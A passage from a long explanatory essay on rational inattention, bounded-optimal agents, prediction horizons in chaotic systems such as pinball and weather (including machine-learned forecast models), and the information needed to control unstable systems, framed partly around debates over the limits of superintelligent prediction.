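Evidence suggests that people divide their attention roughly as the theory predicts. Firms' own circumstances usually vary more than the whole economy does, and in American data prices respond faster to shocks in a firm's sector than to economy-wide ones. A survey of managers in New Zealand found that they knew more about the economy if they expected to change their prices soon or faced more competitors. Brazilian forecasters could update their inflation forecasts on any day, but they did so far more on the day of a monthly contest, when their accuracy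 also rose sharply. Other theories of costly information predict much of this, so the findings support the general idea better than the exact formula.

### Rare jumps

The agent should multiply each quantity's variance by how much errors on it matter. If errors on the least variable quantity matter 64 times as much as errors on the others, its variance of 0.25 counts as 16, and it deserves as much attention as the first quantity. The agent therefore needs to know how much each quantity varies and how much it matters. If it is wrong about either, its largest errors will tend to fall on the quantities it misjudged.

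Suppose the fourth quantity stays constant almost all the time but jumps by 50 once every 10,000 steps on average. Its variance is still about 0.25, since 50² / 10,000 = 0.25. An agent that assumes it follows an ordinary bell curve gives it no attention, even with 6 bits of capacity, and the average squared error is as small as before. But all of that error now comes from the rare jumps, each of which produces a squared error of 2,500.

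This would be a mistake even by the standards of rational inattention. Learning on each step whether a jump has happened takes only about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. With that information, the agent could remove the entire expected error of 0.25. No other use of its capacity reduces error nearly as much per bit, so an agent that knew the true pattern would set up an alarm for jumps and otherwise ignore the quantity. The agent went wrong by assuming a bell curve. Sims pointed out in a later paper, *Rational Inattention*, that economists had often assumed Gaussian uncertainty in problems where they could not justify it as the best choice.

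An agent may also have no way to know that the jumps exist. If it watches this quantity for 1,000 steps, it has a 90% chance of seeing none. In that case it will conclude that the quantity never moves, stop watching, and get no more evidence that might change its mind.

Hiring shows how a mistaken belief about what to ignore can persist. Maćkowiak and colleagues analyse an employer who must accept or reject an applicant. If she thinks the applicant is probably well below the standard, reading the CV carefully isn't worth the effort, so she rejects without looking. Bartoš and colleagues tested this in a field experiment, sending applications under different names and recording whether anyone opened the link to the CV. In selective job markets, employers read the CVs of negatively stereotyped groups less carefully. In the rental market, where landlords accept most people and look for reasons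 to refuse, negatively stereotyped applicants got more scrutiny. In both markets, this pattern of attention made their rejection more likely. An employer who wrongly believes that a group contains few good candidates will therefore miss the ones who could have corrected her.

An agent that knows the correct probabilities may still choose to be unprepared for rare events. *Lack of preparation for rare events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2018) models agents who cannot plan perfectly for every contingency. They prepare until the expected loss from acting badly in a contingency, multiplied by its probability, is the same for each. If normal times have a probability of 99% and a crisis 1%, the expected loss in a crisis is then 99 times as large. The agents prepare even less when limited liability means that others bear part of the loss. An earlier version, *Inattention to Rare Events*, offers the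 model as an explanation of why people were so unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Agents in the model are most exposed when the event is unlikely and the right response is unlike anything they do in normal times.

That policy is sensible if the agent can absorb the losses and average them out over many years, but poor if it cannot recover from a single loss or if the losses fall on people who had no say in the plan. In principle, the payoff function U can include such losses at their full weight, but the agent's designer has to put them there.

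### Bounded optimality

Bits are also an incomplete measure of effort. Whether any setting of a power network's 400 switches would cause a blackout is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, but finding it could mean checking 2⁴⁰⁰ settings if no shortcut exists. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, even though the answer carries the same amount of information if each pair of possibilities is equally likely. They regard mutual information as a good benchmark, best suited to situations where the agent can ask exactly the question it wants and get a clear reply.

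*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) includes computing time in its standard of rationality. It first describes the problems with other standards. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action given its information, without delay, which no real machine can do in any but a very simple world. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually works out what the best action would have been when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could instead choose the best series of computations before each action, but making that choice also takes computing and is often harder than the original problem.

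Russell and Subramanian propose judging an agent's program rather than its single actions or thoughts. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on its machine would do better, on average, in the environments it will face. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds about 67 million bits, so it can hold a finite, though enormous, number of different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules. By definition, a real machine can meet this standard, but Russell and Subramanian had not found the best chess program.

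They do find it for simpler machines. In one example an agent has three procedures for choosing an action:

- The first takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2.
- The second takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5.
- The third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

The agent must act at a moment that could fall anywhere in the next 10 seconds, and it earns the quality of the best procedure it has finished. Running only the third and most accurate procedure gives an expected quality of 0.21, because it finishes in time only 30% of the time. Running only the second gives 0.25, and no sequence of procedures does better. So on this machine the agent should ignore the extra detail that the third procedure takes into account. On a machine four times as fast, the third procedure gives about 0.58 and the second 0.44, so the agent should consider the extra detail. But if the deadline also fell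 within 2.5 seconds instead of 10, the second procedure would again be best, with an expected quality of 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. Slower neural networks read more accurately, but the next letter may arrive before they finish. They compared the best single network with the best sequence of networks, which runs a quick one first and then slower ones while time allows. At the best working speed of about six letters a minute, the sequence did about 7% better with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular, because it always had some answer ready. A quick, rough default is therefore useful even to an agent that can usually do better.

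Their examples assume that what works best today will still work best tomorrow. They later consider agents that learn, and note that an agent whose program is too small may have no stable best configuration. It would then have to adapt to what is coming soon and rewrite itself as those adaptations go out of date.

### Tracking

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that such constant rewriting can help an agent even in a world whose rules never change. They compared learners that converge, or settle on one final answer, with learners that track, or keep updating an approximate answer for the part of the world at hand.

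Even in a world that never changes, an agent with limited memory can do better by continually updating its estimate than by settling on one. In a hypothetical example, a robot wanders along an unchanging circular path, half of it black and half white, and has to predict the colour of the next tile. It can't sense its position, and it can remember only its current estimate of the chance that the next tile is black. If it must settle on one final estimate, the best is 50%, and it will be right half the time. But if it crosses from one colour to the other only once every 50 steps on average, it can be right 98% of the time by updating its estimate to match the last tile it saw. A robot that could sense its position and remember a map wouldn't need to keep updating, since it could learn the path once and be right every time. The limited robot does well because it uses its one estimate for the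 stretch of path it is on and ignores the rest.

Sutton and colleagues first showed this on a small problem they devised, the Black and White problem, where tracking beat every converging method. They then found the same in a larger and more realistic test, a program learning to play Go. The rules of Go never change, but each game reaches different positions, and the program could do better by adjusting its evaluation to those positions than by seeking one evaluation for all positions.

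In a third experiment, Sutton and colleagues added a method that automatically tunes the step size, which sets how far a learner changes its estimate after each new observation. Tuning had a dramatic long-term effect on the learner that tracked, but only a small effect on a comparable problem where the learner converged. A poor step size mainly makes a converging learner take longer to reach the same answer, but it harms a tracking learner indefinitely, because steps that are too large make it react to noise and steps that are too small make it lag behind.

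Economists study tracking in dynamic models of rational inattention, where an agent combines each new, noisy observation with its previous estimate. If a quantity takes a random step with variance 1 in each period, an agent that uses 1 bit per period to track it can keep its mean squared error at 1/3, and one that uses 2 bits can keep it at 1/15. If the agent stops observing the quantity, the error grows by 1 every period. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that in such models an inattentive agent responds to changes too weakly and too late, and that its mistakes persist for some time. Even an agent that used its capacity as well as possible would therefore look slow to an observer who could see everything.

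### Small and big worlds

Whether an agent should ignore evidence depends on how large its memory is relative to the problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World*, a Cambridge working paper by Leung, calls a learning problem a small world if the number of possible states is much smaller than the learner's memory, and a big world otherwise. In small worlds the best way to learn is almost Bayesian, weighing each piece of evidence by how informative it is, but in big worlds it can be very different. Leung proves that some habits psychologists usually class as errors can be optimal in big worlds but never in small ones. These include judging by whatever comes to mind most easily, treating related evidence as independent, and staying overconfident.

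An agent with little memory can do better by ignoring weak evidence, even when that evidence is informative. Suppose a learner wants to know which of two claims is true, and can remember only which one it currently believes. Nine in ten of the signals it receives are weak and point to the truth 55% of the time. The rest are strong and point to the truth 99% of the time. If the learner changes its mind with every signal, it always believes the last one, so it is right about 59% of the time. If it ignores the weak signals, it believes the last strong one and is right 99% of the time, despite discarding nine tenths of its evidence. With a larger memory, it could count all the signals and become nearly certain.

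Leung also proves that different learners must agree in small worlds but can, and sometimes must, disagree in big ones. So two capable systems that see the same evidence about a hard enough question might reach different answers even if neither is badly designed. A larger memory makes some big problems small, as a better sense of position would for the robot, but a problem stays big if it still has too many states.

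### What the agent has to know

All of this work describes the best policy for an agent that already has the right numbers, either from its designer or from its own long experience. Rational inattention requires a list of quantities, with a variance and a stake for each. Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer knows how good each procedure is, how long it takes, and how likely each deadline is.

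Maćkowiak and colleagues defend the assumption that people allocate attention optimally for decisions they make repeatedly. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day learns which lines to look at, and a driver learns where to expect road signs, without working out an optimal policy each time. They expect the theory to fit new, quick, one-off decisions less well. If the car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control, for example, the driver is unlikely to pick out the most useful information quickly. The theory's mathematics still works if the agent's beliefs are wrong, but they warn that wrong beliefs may do more damage than in other models, because such beliefs also distort what the agent looks at.

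Extra computing power can make up for some of what an agent doesn't know, such as its deadlines. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs the best procedure for a time budget of 1 unit, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it receives a signal to act. On a machine four times as fast, this program does at least as well as the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines. They also prove that an agent can learn from experience how good its procedures are and come close to the best program, but only if the future resembles the past. They call that requirement too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change the situations it meets.

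More speed does not help in the same way when a quantity is missing from the agent's list or wrongly ranked last. The agent can guard against such mistakes by using some capacity to check things that seem unimportant. Suppose the agent in the worked example sets aside a tenth of its 3 bits for these checks. If its variance estimates are correct, its total error rises from 3.25 to about 3.7. If the fourth quantity's true variance is 16 instead of 0.25, the agent's error without checks is 19. If the checks reveal this quickly, the agent can reallocate its remaining 2.7 bits and reduce the error to about 9.7. The checks are therefore worth making if the chance of such a mistake is more than about one in twenty.

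An agent deciding what to ignore needs only a rough estimate of the chance that it has wrongly judged something unimportant, which is easier to get than the exact variance of everything it ignores. But it has to base that estimate on how often its past judgements of importance proved wrong, and if it has rarely checked them, it will have found few of its mistakes. It can also check only things that its sensors can reach and that it can recognise as separate quantities.

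## How far ahead can more computing power see?

In a chaotic system, an agent can know exactly which quantities matter, watch all of them closely, and still fail to forecast them more than a short time ahead. Small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so any error in the agent's first measurement grows until its forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The time this takes is called the prediction horizon.

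### A formula for the horizon

If errors grow at a rate λ, then after a time t

error = initial error × exp(λt)

Setting the error equal to the largest one the agent can tolerate, and solving for the time, gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

T is the prediction horizon when the tolerated error equals the error of a guess based on long-run averages. The formula is approximate because errors grow more slowly as they approach that size.

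The horizon grows with the logarithm of precision, so equal increases in precision extend it by less and less. Suppose errors double every day, so that λ is about 0.69 per day. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely then adds 3.3 days to the horizon, however precise the original measurement was, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds ten days. Predicting a month further ahead requires a measurement about a billion times more precise.

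Computing power can't replace that measurement. Imagine a system whose state is an endless string of 0s and 1s. Each step deletes the front digit, and an observer sees only the new front digit. (If the string is read as a binary fraction, deleting its first digit doubles the gap between two nearby numbers.) An agent that has measured the next 20 digits can forecast 20 steps perfectly with almost no computing, but it can only guess at the 21st, however large its computer. In a real system, computing can improve the starting estimate, for example by combining many rough measurements, but it needs the measurements first.

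In the same example, an agent that tracks the chaotic system instead of forecasting once must take in one new digit at every step to keep predicting 20 steps ahead. If errors double every day, old measurements lose one bit of useful information per day for each independent way in which errors can grow. The agent must keep devoting some of its attention to new measurements to see as far ahead as it did the day before.

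### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, calculated how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap L of 5 cm between any two. The ball moves at a constant speed and bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

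Two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart, strike the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces at those points differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

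After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has become 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the centre of a disk, the other misses it.

An initial error of a tenth of a millimetre grows past 2 cm on the 4th bounce. An error a thousand times smaller does so on the 8th, and an atom-sized one on the 12th. Each thousandfold gain in precision therefore delays this by about four bounces.

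Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball beyond 12 bounces, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The more exactly the ball's position is known, the less certain its velocity is. A quantum calculation does not avoid this limit, because the wave that describes the ball spreads out as fast as the error in an ordinary calculation, until the ball has some chance of being almost anywhere.

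The uncertainty principle limits prediction less here than Heninger suggests. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it allows an initial error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. The vibrating atoms in the ball and disks may well impose a coarser limit, closer to the one he used. But even if his limit is too coarse by a factor of ten million, the horizon moves only from 12 bounces to about 22, because it depends on the logarithm of the initial error.

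### Ceilings for any intelligence

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson generalise this argument. They define a superintelligence as a system with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as the laws of physics allow. Any limit on such a system also applies to everything less intelligent.

Chaos also amplifies errors from sources other than atoms. Instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, outside influences reach every system, and people have tested each theory only within some range. An agent can reduce some of these errors but not all, so beyond some point extra intelligence does little to improve detailed forecasts.

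However, Heninger and Johnson add that an agent can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when it can't predict particular events. An agent that can't predict which digit will be at the front of the string after a thousand steps can still predict that, for a typical string, about half the digits will be 1s. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in Cardiff on a given day next July, but weather records show how often it rains there in July, and someone designing a drain needs only that frequency.

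The statistics of a chaotic system are not always predictable either. They may drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it starts. Heninger and Johnson note that a few regularities sometimes remain even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. A superintelligence might find other such regularities that people have missed, but it could not recover the details lost to chaos.

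### Weather forecasts

Weather is a good place to test these claims because forecasters have scored their predictions for decades. A common measure is the correlation between a forecast's departures from normal conditions and the actual departures, and forecasters usually call a forecast useful if that correlation is at least 60%. By that standard, the best forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), were useful about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier, according to *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Atlantic hurricane forecasts improved even faster. The average error in a storm's predicted track five days ahead was smaller in 2016 than the two-day error had been in 1990.

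The horizon lengthened by about one day per decade while computing power grew enormously. Heninger and Johnson guess that the improvement was roughly steady because computing power grew exponentially while the problem got exponentially harder. The formula for T would produce that pattern, since each extra day requires multiplying the precision by the same factor. Progress can therefore continue despite logarithmic returns, as long as the inputs keep growing exponentially.

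Zhang and colleagues asked whether that progress could continue forever. They ran ECMWF's physics-based model for 20 days from six starting dates, ten times for each date, with small differences between the runs. In one set of runs, the differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and in the other they were a tenth as large. They took the limit of predictability to be the time at which the runs differed as much as randomly chosen weather. That limit was about 10 to 12 days with present-day uncertainty and about 14 to 15 days with a tenth of it. Errors grew similarly in a single pair of runs on a finer American model.

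If errors merely doubled every day or so, further cuts in the starting error would keep adding days. Zhang and colleagues found that tiny errors grow much faster than larger ones, because they begin in clouds and thunderstorms and then spread to larger weather systems. They fitted the growth with the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a share of its maximum. The term aε is ordinary exponential growth, and b is a steady supply of new error from small-scale processes such as storms. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as the error nears its maximum. If b is zero, the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision. Any positive b makes the horizon finite even with a perfect measurement, because small-scale processes soon introduce error.

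Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.7 per day, b is 0.0006 per day, and the starting error has 1% of the maximum energy. (An error ten times smaller has a hundredth of the energy.) The equation then gives these gains:

| Starting error | Days gained if b = 0 | Days gained if b = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times smaller | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| A hundred times smaller | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| None at all | no limit | 3.6 |

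Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their fitted values. Cutting the starting error tenfold might extend forecasts by three to five days, but after that, even near-perfect measurement might add only hours or minutes. They put the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at about two weeks. Forecasts of features under 200 km across lose all skill within three days.

The physicist Tim Palmer describes this stricter limit in his 2024 article *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. It seems, he writes, that nobody can forecast a turbulent fluid beyond a fixed time, however small the initial uncertainty, because errors spread faster at smaller scales. If errors take four days to spread from 1,000-km weather systems to the whole globe, two days to spread from 500-km systems to 1,000-km ones, one day for the step below that, and so on, then measuring ever smaller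 features extends the forecast by 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … days, which never exceeds eight. In pinball, by contrast, an infinitely precise measurement would give an infinite horizon.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found the same flattening in a German physics-based model. They reduced the starting error in ten steps, from its present size to a thousandth of that. Until the error was about a tenth of its present size, each halving lengthened the forecast horizon by about the same amount. With smaller errors, the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days by their criterion.

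### What machine-learned forecasts show

Since 2023, machine-learned models have complicated this picture. They learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere usually develops, instead of calculating the weather from equations as physics-based models do. ECMWF's machine-learned model, AIFS, became fully operational on 25 February 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, its errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model for most variables, out to 15 days. For rain, that gives up to one extra day of useful forecast. The physics-based model is still needed for fine detail, because AIFS works on a grid of 31 km instead of 9 km. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding constraints to keep AIFS's output physically consistent substantially improved its rain forecasts.

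These models could have shown that the two-week limit was an artefact of the older ones. Selz and Craig tested six of them with tiny starting errors, and none reproduced the growth of small errors in a physically consistent way. Some runs showed no limit, with every cut in the starting error adding the same extra forecast time. Others showed a limit, of around 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but it came from numerical noise that the computers introduced. When Selz and Craig moved two of the models from graphics chips to ordinary processors, the noise and the rapid early error growth disappeared.

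Selz and Craig trace the problem to the training data. Records of past weather are estimates, with errors about a thousand times larger than those in the test, so they contain no examples of how such tiny errors grow. This does not seem to harm everyday forecasts, which start with much larger errors. But a model can therefore be among the best forecasters in the world and still be a poor guide to how far ahead anyone can forecast. A planner that used such a model to judge how far ahead it could predict would be overconfident.

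Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from one of the same models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast. They ran forecasts of past weather, compared them with what actually happened, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times they tuned over 32 days, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the 60% standard.

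Vonich and Hakim interpret this as proof that, given the right starting conditions, a model can follow the real atmosphere for about a month. They think the simplest explanation is that the atmosphere is predictable at least that far ahead at large scales, and that errors in small storms may affect large weather systems only weakly.

The method needs to know the weather it is supposed to predict, so the result does not show that anyone could make such a forecast. Vonich and Hakim say that finding these starting conditions in advance remains an open problem. Longer forecasts also required ever finer adjustments, as one would expect from the logarithm in the formula. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, tuning stopped helping at around 14 days, and going further took 64-bit numbers.

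It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from a better picture of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting conditions to a different machine-learned model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%. That was on the fourth day, when GraphCast's error had fallen by 62%. Part of the difference may be because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the tuned data. But the tuned conditions may also have contained errors that happened to cancel GraphCast's own.

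Vonich and Hakim tested this possibility in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They first tuned GraphCast's internal settings instead of the starting conditions, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. Then they tuned both at once, accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model, Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. The earlier tuned conditions had therefore probably corrected for GraphCast's errors as well as errors in the weather record.

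The conventional estimate of about two weeks seems better supported. Physics-based models with different designs and resolutions give similar estimates, while the evidence for a month comes from a model that doesn't realistically simulate the growth of small errors, which is the process thought to set the limit. The two-week estimate could still be wrong, because the physics-based models may share a mistake and nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one storm changed. But even if the longer estimate is right, a superhuman AI could forecast detailed weather only weeks ahead, and only if it could measure the atmosphere far better than anyone does now.

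Forecasts of probabilities reach further ahead than forecasts of a single outcome. Vonich and Hakim cite work in which collections of forecasts, averaged to cancel random errors, keep some skill for up to about 23 days. So an agent can still predict something beyond the limit on detailed forecasts, but its forecasts gradually become vaguer until they contain only what the season and place imply.

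### Forecasting human affairs

Elections and wars have no equations like those for weather. Researchers have not agreed on which quantities to measure, and no model is good enough to test how far outcomes diverge after one small change. The claim that human affairs can be predicted only a short way ahead therefore relies on other evidence.

AI Impacts concludes in its wiki that brain activity can be chaotic or non-chaotic at most scales, and can switch between the two. This makes it hard to show that an unbroken chain amplifies the motion of atoms into a person's decisions, though AI Impacts considers such a chain likely in at least some important part of the brain, some of the time. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

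How much the unpredictability of individual brains limits forecasts of public events depends on how many people decide those events. Random differences among millions of voters may largely cancel out, much as an insurer can predict next year's car accidents without knowing who will have them. Nothing averages out in this way when one leader decides whether to start a war. The same forecaster could therefore predict birth rates further ahead than a coup, even if both depend on equally unpredictable brains.

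According to AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that performing as well as possible takes more skill for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is still possible, than for long-term goals, where no one can do better than follow rules of thumb. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI might have a large advantage over people at writing a legal brief and a much smaller one at running a company for twenty years.

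The Swedish data are weak support for this. Voters and boards choose leaders for many qualities besides cognitive ability, and the data cover only the human range, so they are little evidence of what a much more capable system could do with a long-term goal. AI Impacts also suggests that how long a goal takes matters less than how chaotic the situation is. A harbour master can plan around next year's tides more easily than a general can plan next week's battle.

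Comparing people's scores with machines' is a more direct test, but the results are easy to misread. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better. Suppose that on some set of questions the best possible forecast, given everything anyone could learn in advance, is 80%. Even a perfect forecaster would then average 0.16, because one event in five still fails to happen. Someone who always says 70% would average 0.17, and someone who always says 50% would score 0.25.

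The perfect forecaster scores only 0.01 better than the one who says 70%, and detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take around 250 independent questions. If an AI and a team of trained people score about the same, the people may be close to the best possible score, or the contest may have too few questions to show a difference. If the AI scores clearly better, the people had not reached the best possible score, but the AI may be close to it. Nobody knows what that score is, because nobody knows the best possible probability for a real election.

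People who expect AI never to do much better than trained forecasters at questions like these are claiming both that the ceiling on accuracy is low and that people are already close to it. Chaos is evidence for a low ceiling, but it doesn't show how close people are to it.

### Whether people have used up the regularities

Critics of the argument from chaos think it ignores how much of the world is predictable. In its simple version, the argument is that a superintelligence could not plan well enough to be a serious threat, because planning requires prediction and nobody can predict chaotic systems, which are common, for long. The critics point out that these premises are equally true of humans, who nevertheless cross oceans and build cities. To show that a superintelligence would be little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities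 worth finding. Nobody has shown this, and anyone trying to show it would also have to explain why human knowledge keeps growing.

Heninger anticipated part of this objection. He notes that some people are much better at pinball than others because good players avoid the region where the ball moves chaotically. They catch it with the flippers and send it up a chosen ramp, which brings it back to them. His critics answer that this makes the 12-bounce limit almost irrelevant to how well anyone can play, since the best players rarely need even three bounces. The critics are right that a limit on predicting a system is not the same as a limit on doing well in it, but whether an agent can usually avoid what it can't predict is a separate question.

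Heninger and Johnson write that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to outperform humans, a concession their critics sometimes overlook. A task might leave little room for two reasons. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that no person or machine could do it well. Chaos can make a task hard in this second way, but whether it does so in a particular case depends on how well people do the task now as well as on the best performance possible.

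In simplified pinball, a player with a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre can predict 3 bounces, and atomic precision would raise the limit to 11. That is still only a few bounces, but it is almost four times as many. The best weather forecasts have improved from 7 days ahead to about 10, and the conventional estimate of the limit is 14 or 15. Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining gap as ample room for improvement and expect that using it would bring enormous benefits to society. They estimate that halving the error in the starting measurements would add about two days.

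Small gains in prediction can also be worth a lot to whoever has them first. An investor who correctly puts an event at 80% when the market price implies 70% expects to make 10 cents on every 70 cents invested, even though the investor's expected Brier score is only 0.01 better than the market's. An agent with this advantage on thousands of questions at once could become very powerful without seeing much further ahead than anyone else.

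People had evidently not found all the regularities even in weather, the textbook example of chaos. AIFS, a machine-learned weather model, cut forecast errors by 5 to 15% by learning from records that meteorologists had already had for years, in a field they had studied intensively with some of the world's largest computers. But the gain was at most about a day of lead time for rain, roughly what the field had been adding every decade. Other fields may have more structure left to find, particularly ones that fewer people have studied or that have kept worse records, though poor records may also limit what a more capable system could learn.

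## Can an agent control what it cannot predict?

People live comfortably with weather that nobody can forecast a month ahead. They own coats, build roofs and store grain without knowing which days it will rain. Critics of the argument from chaos think intelligence mostly works this way. In their view, an intelligent agent steers the world towards outcomes it wants, and needs a forecast only when its actions depend on one.

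In AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger argued that players who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics reply that moving a ball and predicting it are different skills, and that his 12-bounce calculation does not include a player. One claims that professionals, who avoid the chaotic parts of the board, can keep a ball in play for days, until they tire.

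### Fast, simple control

A pendulum balanced upright falls if it leans even slightly. But a motor with no sensor and no model of the pendulum can keep it upright by shaking the pivot up and down fast enough, and the pendulum then swings back to upright after a nudge. For a 20 cm pendulum with a weight at its tip and a pivot that moves 1 cm either side of its middle position, about 32 shakes a second are enough. The same method can hold up a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, which moves chaotically when it swings freely.

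A controller usually measures the system and corrects it repeatedly. One critic argues that faster control, better prediction and stronger corrections can then substitute for one another. For example, fusion reactors confine turbulent plasma with control systems that are extremely fast but not very sophisticated.

Balancing a stick on a fingertip shows why speed helps. Suppose the stick is light, with a weight on top, and the person takes 0.2 seconds to react. If the stick is a metre long, a lean nearly doubles in that time. If it is 10 cm long, the lean grows about sevenfold, which is why short sticks are hard to balance. If a machine reacted in 0.01 seconds, the short stick's lean would grow by only 10% before the machine responded. The machine would still have to predict, but only as far ahead as its reaction time.

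### Steering a chaotic system with small pushes

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a way to steer a chaotic system with tiny adjustments. Chaotic motion contains infinitely many paths that would repeat forever if the system were exactly on one of them. All of these paths are unstable, so the system follows one for a while, drifts off, and passes close to another. The controller chooses one and works in four steps:

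1. It watches the system for long enough to locate the path, and learns how quickly nearby states move away from it and how they respond to a small change in something adjustable, such as a voltage.
2. It waits until the system happens to wander close to the path.
3. It makes a small change, calculated to bring the system back towards the path on its next pass.
4. It measures the system again and makes another change, for as long as it wants to hold the path.

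In the earlier example of an endless string of 0s and 1s, read as a binary fraction, each step doubles the fraction and drops any whole number that results. One third becomes two thirds, and two thirds becomes four thirds, which drops to one third, so a number that starts at exactly one third alternates between the two forever. Any deviation from this path doubles at every step.

Suppose an agent can push the number by up to 0.01 per step. If the number is 0.337, it will land next at 0.674, about 0.007 too high, which the agent can correct. The agent can catch the number whenever it comes within 0.005 of either point, which takes about a hundred steps on average. If the agent can measure the number to within 0.0001, pushes smaller than 0.001 will then hold it there. An agent that can push by at most 0.001 could hold the number equally well, but would wait about a thousand steps to catch it.

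These small pushes can hold the system only on paths it could follow without them. Keeping the number at 0.3 would take a push of 0.3 at every step, because the system would otherwise move it to 0.6.

Some critics conclude that sensitivity to small changes makes chaotic systems easier to control, because if the flap of a butterfly's wings can start a hurricane, another flap could prevent one. That may be true in principle, but even if small interventions are enough, the agent has to find the right ones in time and keep making them. Weather contains a great many small disturbances that grow within hours. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that people can partly control weather, for example by seeding clouds, but notes that they would have to adjust their interventions daily as new uncertainty grows.

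### The data-rate theorem

Control theorists have calculated the least information that such steering requires. In their models, a controller learns about an unstable system only through a channel that carries a limited number of bits per step. The basic result, the data-rate theorem, concerns linear systems, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effects. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter.

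The reasoning is short for a system with one quantity to control. Suppose any error grows by a factor a at each step, and the controller knows only that the state lies somewhere in an interval of width W. With R bits of feedback it can learn which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains the state, and correct for the middle of that part. Its uncertainty is now W/2^R. By the next step the system has stretched this to aW/2^R, which is smaller than W only if

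R > log₂(a)

In Heninger's simplified pinball, errors grow at least fivefold with each bounce. With 2 bits of feedback per bounce, the uncertainty grows by a quarter each time, and the controller eventually loses control of the ball. With 3 bits, it shrinks by three eighths. The controller needs an average of more than log₂(5), or about 2.32, bits per bounce for as long as it controls the ball. A better computer can't reduce this number, because the controller lacks information about the ball.

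Small disturbances make the requirement a little stricter. If each bounce also adds 0.1 mm of new uncertainty, the interval settles at these widths:

| Parts the controller can distinguish | Bits per bounce | Width of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | grows without limit |
| 5 | 2.32 | grows without limit, but slowly |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.6 mm |
| 8 | 3 | 0.27 mm |
| 16 | 4 | 0.15 mm |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 mm |

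Just above the minimum, a fraction of a bit more information is enough to go from losing the ball to holding it to within a millimetre. Beyond about 4 bits, more information barely helps.

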